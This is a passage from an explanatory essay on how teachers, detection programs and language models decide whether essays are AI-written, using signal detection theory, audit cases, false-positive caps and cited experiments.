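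A school could tell its teachers that honest reports will serve them best and provide the formula on request. Only one of the 60 students who didn't see the figures asked for the formula afterwards. Asking without payment may also work. In an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, described in 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, theoretically sound payments didn't always produce better data than unpaid questions. But none of these participants feared blame for an honest answer, so the studies can't show that unpaid teachers would answer honestly.

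### Essays of known origin

To score a probability, the school has to know the truth. Economists have designed ways to pay for honest answers without knowing the truth, for example by comparing people's reports with one another. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 of these methods and finds that the evidence that they make people more honest is limited and generally weak.

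Audit cases are a more direct solution. The school places essays of known origin among the ordinary ones and records how teachers judge them. It can write some with chatbots and take others from before chatbots existed. The school can then detect misses as easily as false alarms and estimate each teacher's d′, c and calibration. No real student faces an accusation if the school stops the process as soon as a teacher flags an audit essay.

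Estimating a judge's bias reliably takes many cases. Suppose a teacher with the same error rates as the reluctant judge in the invented example reads 50 AI essays and 50 human ones. Her c of 0.51 has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. With only 20 audit essays, the margin is more than 0.6, so the school couldn't tell her from a neutral judge. Most schools would have to pool results across a department or over several years. Pooled results show whether teachers in general are too cautious, but they are little help in assessing any one teacher.

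The school can also pay teachers by Brier score on the audit essays alone. If a teacher can't tell which essays are audits, she has the same reason to be honest about all of them. But if only a tenth of the essays are audits, the payment covers a tenth of her reports, while the fear of blame applies to the other nine-tenths. The judge with the 0.1 loss would then report 49% for any belief between 50% and about 85%. To make up for this, the school would have to pay roughly ten times as much per audit essay.

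Unrepresentative audit essays can distort both teachers' measured accuracy and their expectations. Essays from an old chatbot will make teachers look better at spotting AI writing than they are. If half the audit essays are AI-made and teachers see their results, the teachers may come to overestimate how often students submit AI-made work. People in the fingerprint experiments also changed their expectations when feedback showed them how common matches were.

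A forensic laboratory in Houston routinely runs hidden tests, so they are practical. There is much less evidence that they change anyone's threshold. The Houston program had no comparison group, and no one appears to have tried audit cases with teachers who judge AI authorship.

### Who checks the verdict, and who sees it

The school can also look for misses among ordinary essays. In the earlier example, the school discovers 90% of false alarms but only 10% of misses. If it discovered 30% of misses instead, the teacher's threshold would fall from 90% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, without any increase in the penalty.

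To find more misses, the school could interview the students who submitted a random sample of the essays that teachers had passed. This is Prendergast's remedy of checking cases that nobody has complained about, and its support is mostly theoretical. Interviews are also unreliable evidence of authorship, and most of the students required to attend might be innocent.

Judges have less reason to fear blame if their individual verdicts stay confidential. In Leaver's model, the bias disappears if outsiders never learn about mistakes. A teacher could tell an integrity officer how likely she thinks it is that AI wrote an assignment. The officer would decide whether to look further and would sign any accusation. The officer would then face the penalty for mistakes and might become cautious too, but the school would still get the teacher's undistorted estimate.

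Confidentiality has limits. An accused student needs to see the evidence and challenge it, so an anonymous estimate of 85% can justify a closer look but not a finding of guilt. A court may also order the school to reveal who said what. Some reluctance to accuse doesn't come from fear of blame, so confidentiality won't remove it. The judges in the £2 lie-detection experiment were anonymous and still made few accusations.

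A second reader can improve the evidence itself. If two readers each perform like the invented reluctant judge, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent, a school that acts only when both say "AI" catches 36% of chatbot essays and accuses 1% of human authors. If it acts when either says "AI", it catches 84% and accuses 19%. The rule for combining verdicts is also a threshold, and requiring both readers to agree may make the school's decisions even more cautious when the readers are already too cautious.

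If the two teachers report probabilities instead of verdicts, the school can combine their opinions before applying its threshold. If their errors are independent, the best combination raises d′ from 1.53 to 2.16. The gain is smaller if they share mistaken ideas about chatbot prose. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, d′ rises only to 1.77.

The second reader mustn't see the first reader's opinion, because that could lead to herding. The expert readers whose majority vote was almost always right also worked separately, but they knew chatbot prose well, so two ordinary teachers might be much less accurate.

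### An "unsure" answer with a price

A teacher who is too uncertain to give a verdict could send the essay for a second look. This option needs to carry a penalty, as does a forensic examiner's "inconclusive", or she may choose it for nearly every essay.

Suppose the penalty is 3 units for a false alarm, 1 for a miss, and 0.5 for answering "unsure". The teacher should say "AI" if they think the probability of AI is above 83%, "human" if they think it is below 50%, and "unsure" in between. If the penalty for "unsure" is 0.75 or more, it is never the best answer, because the better of the other two answers has an expected penalty of at most 0.75, which occurs when the probability of AI is 75%.

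The penalty for answering "unsure" should equal the school's loss from a second look. The school could impose it by having the teacher attend the interview with the student, which takes her time but doesn't label her answer a mistake. As with the penalty for misses, the calculation will be wrong if she has losses that the school doesn't know about. If the penalty for "unsure" is 0.5 units, a teacher who expects to lose 9 units from a false alarm will give that answer even when she thinks there is a 94% chance that the work is AI-made.

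### Practice with feedback

Better payoffs can't help a judge who can't recognize AI writing. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether feedback improves that ability. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. In each pair, one passage was the original continuation of a human text and the other was GPT-4o's. For each of 17 pairs, participants chose the passage they thought was human and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they were right, and the others got their results only at the end.

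The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the other group 55.4%. With feedback, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial, while the other group didn't improve. The two scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 and 0.19 for judging one text at a time.

Feedback also made confidence a better guide to accuracy. The two groups were about equally confident on average. But people without feedback made the most errors when they were most confident, and they were right less than half the time at the top of the confidence scale. People with feedback were mostly right when they were most confident.

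People without feedback did far better when the passage they found easier to read was the human one, which suggests that they mistook readability for a sign of a human author. This difference was smaller in the feedback group. Some people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a false theory that nothing corrected. Many teachers also get no feedback on their judgments.

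The improvement is real but too small to help much in deciding whether to accuse a student. With equal base rates, a judge with a d′ of 0.55 who says "AI" only when the probability is at least 75% should catch only about 4% of chatbot texts. Longer training might achieve more, since the feedback group was still improving, but the experiment covered one session and one chatbot. It also couldn't show whether feedback changes anyone's criterion, because participants always had one passage of each kind to compare. For teachers, its most useful finding may be that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

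### Caps on false positives

An institution can set a limit on false alarms and catch as much AI writing as possible within it, instead of estimating how bad each error is. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call this limit a policy cap and apply it to detection programs. Each program gives a text a score, and a cap of 1% requires a cut-off score that flags no more than 1% of human texts. The cap means the same thing for every program, even though a score of 0.7 from one doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another.

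Jabarian and Imas tested four programs on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and on matching passages from four AI models released in 2025. The table shows the share of AI passages each program missed under three caps, as a range across the four AI models.

| Program | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
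| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (free, open-source) | Over 99% | Over 99% | 97–98% |

Tightening the cap from 1% to 0.5% makes GPTZero useless. It flagged 0.7% of the human passages, or about 14, at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9. Those passages seem to have had scores as high as the AI ones, so the only cut-off that met the stricter cap was one that flagged nothing. OriginalityAI's misses rise more gradually. Pangram's misses barely rise, because its scores for human and AI passages hardly overlap.

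Under a strict cap on false alarms, human judges miss most AI texts unless they are very good at spotting them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a judge with a d′ of 1 catches 9% of AI texts, one with a d′ of 2 catches 37%, and one with a d′ of 3 catches 75%. A judge also can't follow the cap directly, because she doesn't know which of her accusations are false, so the school would have to estimate her false-alarm rate from audit cases. Limits on how many patients a radiologist may recall are easier to enforce, but they count correct recalls as well as false alarms.

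Even a strict cap on false alarms doesn't guarantee that most accusations are right when AI essays are rare. Suppose a program has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 97% of AI essays. Among 1,000 essays of which only 10 are AI-made, it flags about 10 AI essays and 10 human ones, so about half the accused students are innocent. A school that wants to be 75% sure before accusing anyone would need a stricter cap.

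Very strict caps are also hard to verify. One false alarm in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, so this collection is too small to confirm the 0.01% cap that Jabarian and Imas also tried. They chose the cut-offs on the same passages they used to report the results, which may make the programs look slightly better than they would on new texts.

A detector can stay within its false-alarm cap while missing much more AI text. Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram missed at most 5% in any category. Rewriting AI text doesn't change the false-alarm rate, so a school that monitored only that rate wouldn't notice the extra misses. Jabarian and Imas expect detectors and evasion tools to keep changing, and recommend routine public audits so that institutions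 can reset their thresholds.

### AI judges have a criterion too

A school might instead ask a general-purpose chatbot for the verdict, since a chatbot has no career at risk. But its answers also depend on a criterion, which small changes to the question can shift. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six small open-weight language models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. He tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. He took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the words "human" and "AI", which also show how strongly it favored one.

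Some prompts included a sentence saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-made. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text whatever the prompt said. Sensitivity changed much less and in no consistent direction, as signal detection theory predicts.

An ideal judge who hears that the AI share is 80% instead of 20% should multiply the odds of AI authorship by 16. Before post-training, the models multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4, so they adjusted too little, like the people in the dot experiment. After post-training, five of the six adjusted too much, multiplying the odds by about 40 to more than 50,000, while the sixth still adjusted too little. One model's shift in log-odds was about half as large when the sentence gave the human share first.

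Even the order of the two possible answers could change a model's verdict. One model, before post-training, labelled 89% of a set of short chat messages "AI" with one order and none with the other. A school that uses a chatbot as a judge should therefore use the same prompt every time, test it on essays of known origin and set its own cut-off for the model's scores.

A new cut-off helps only if the scores rank AI texts above human ones, and many of these models ranked human texts higher. Yet simple classifiers that Laubrock trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages and higher values for longer texts, so the models' internal activity contained information that their answers didn't reflect.

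Larger commercial models had trouble with the chat messages too. In a pilot test, four such models each labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as "AI", although two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written those messages. Extra training on about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts improved one small model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but reversed its answers about chats. An AI judge that passes an audit on one kind of writing therefore needs another before a school uses it on a different kind.

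Laubrock varied what the models were told about the base rate, but not the penalty for an error. Telling a model that false accusations are nine times as bad as misses might also shift its criterion, but the size of any shift is unknown. A school that gets a probability from the model can apply the 9:1 ratio itself after checking the model's calibration.
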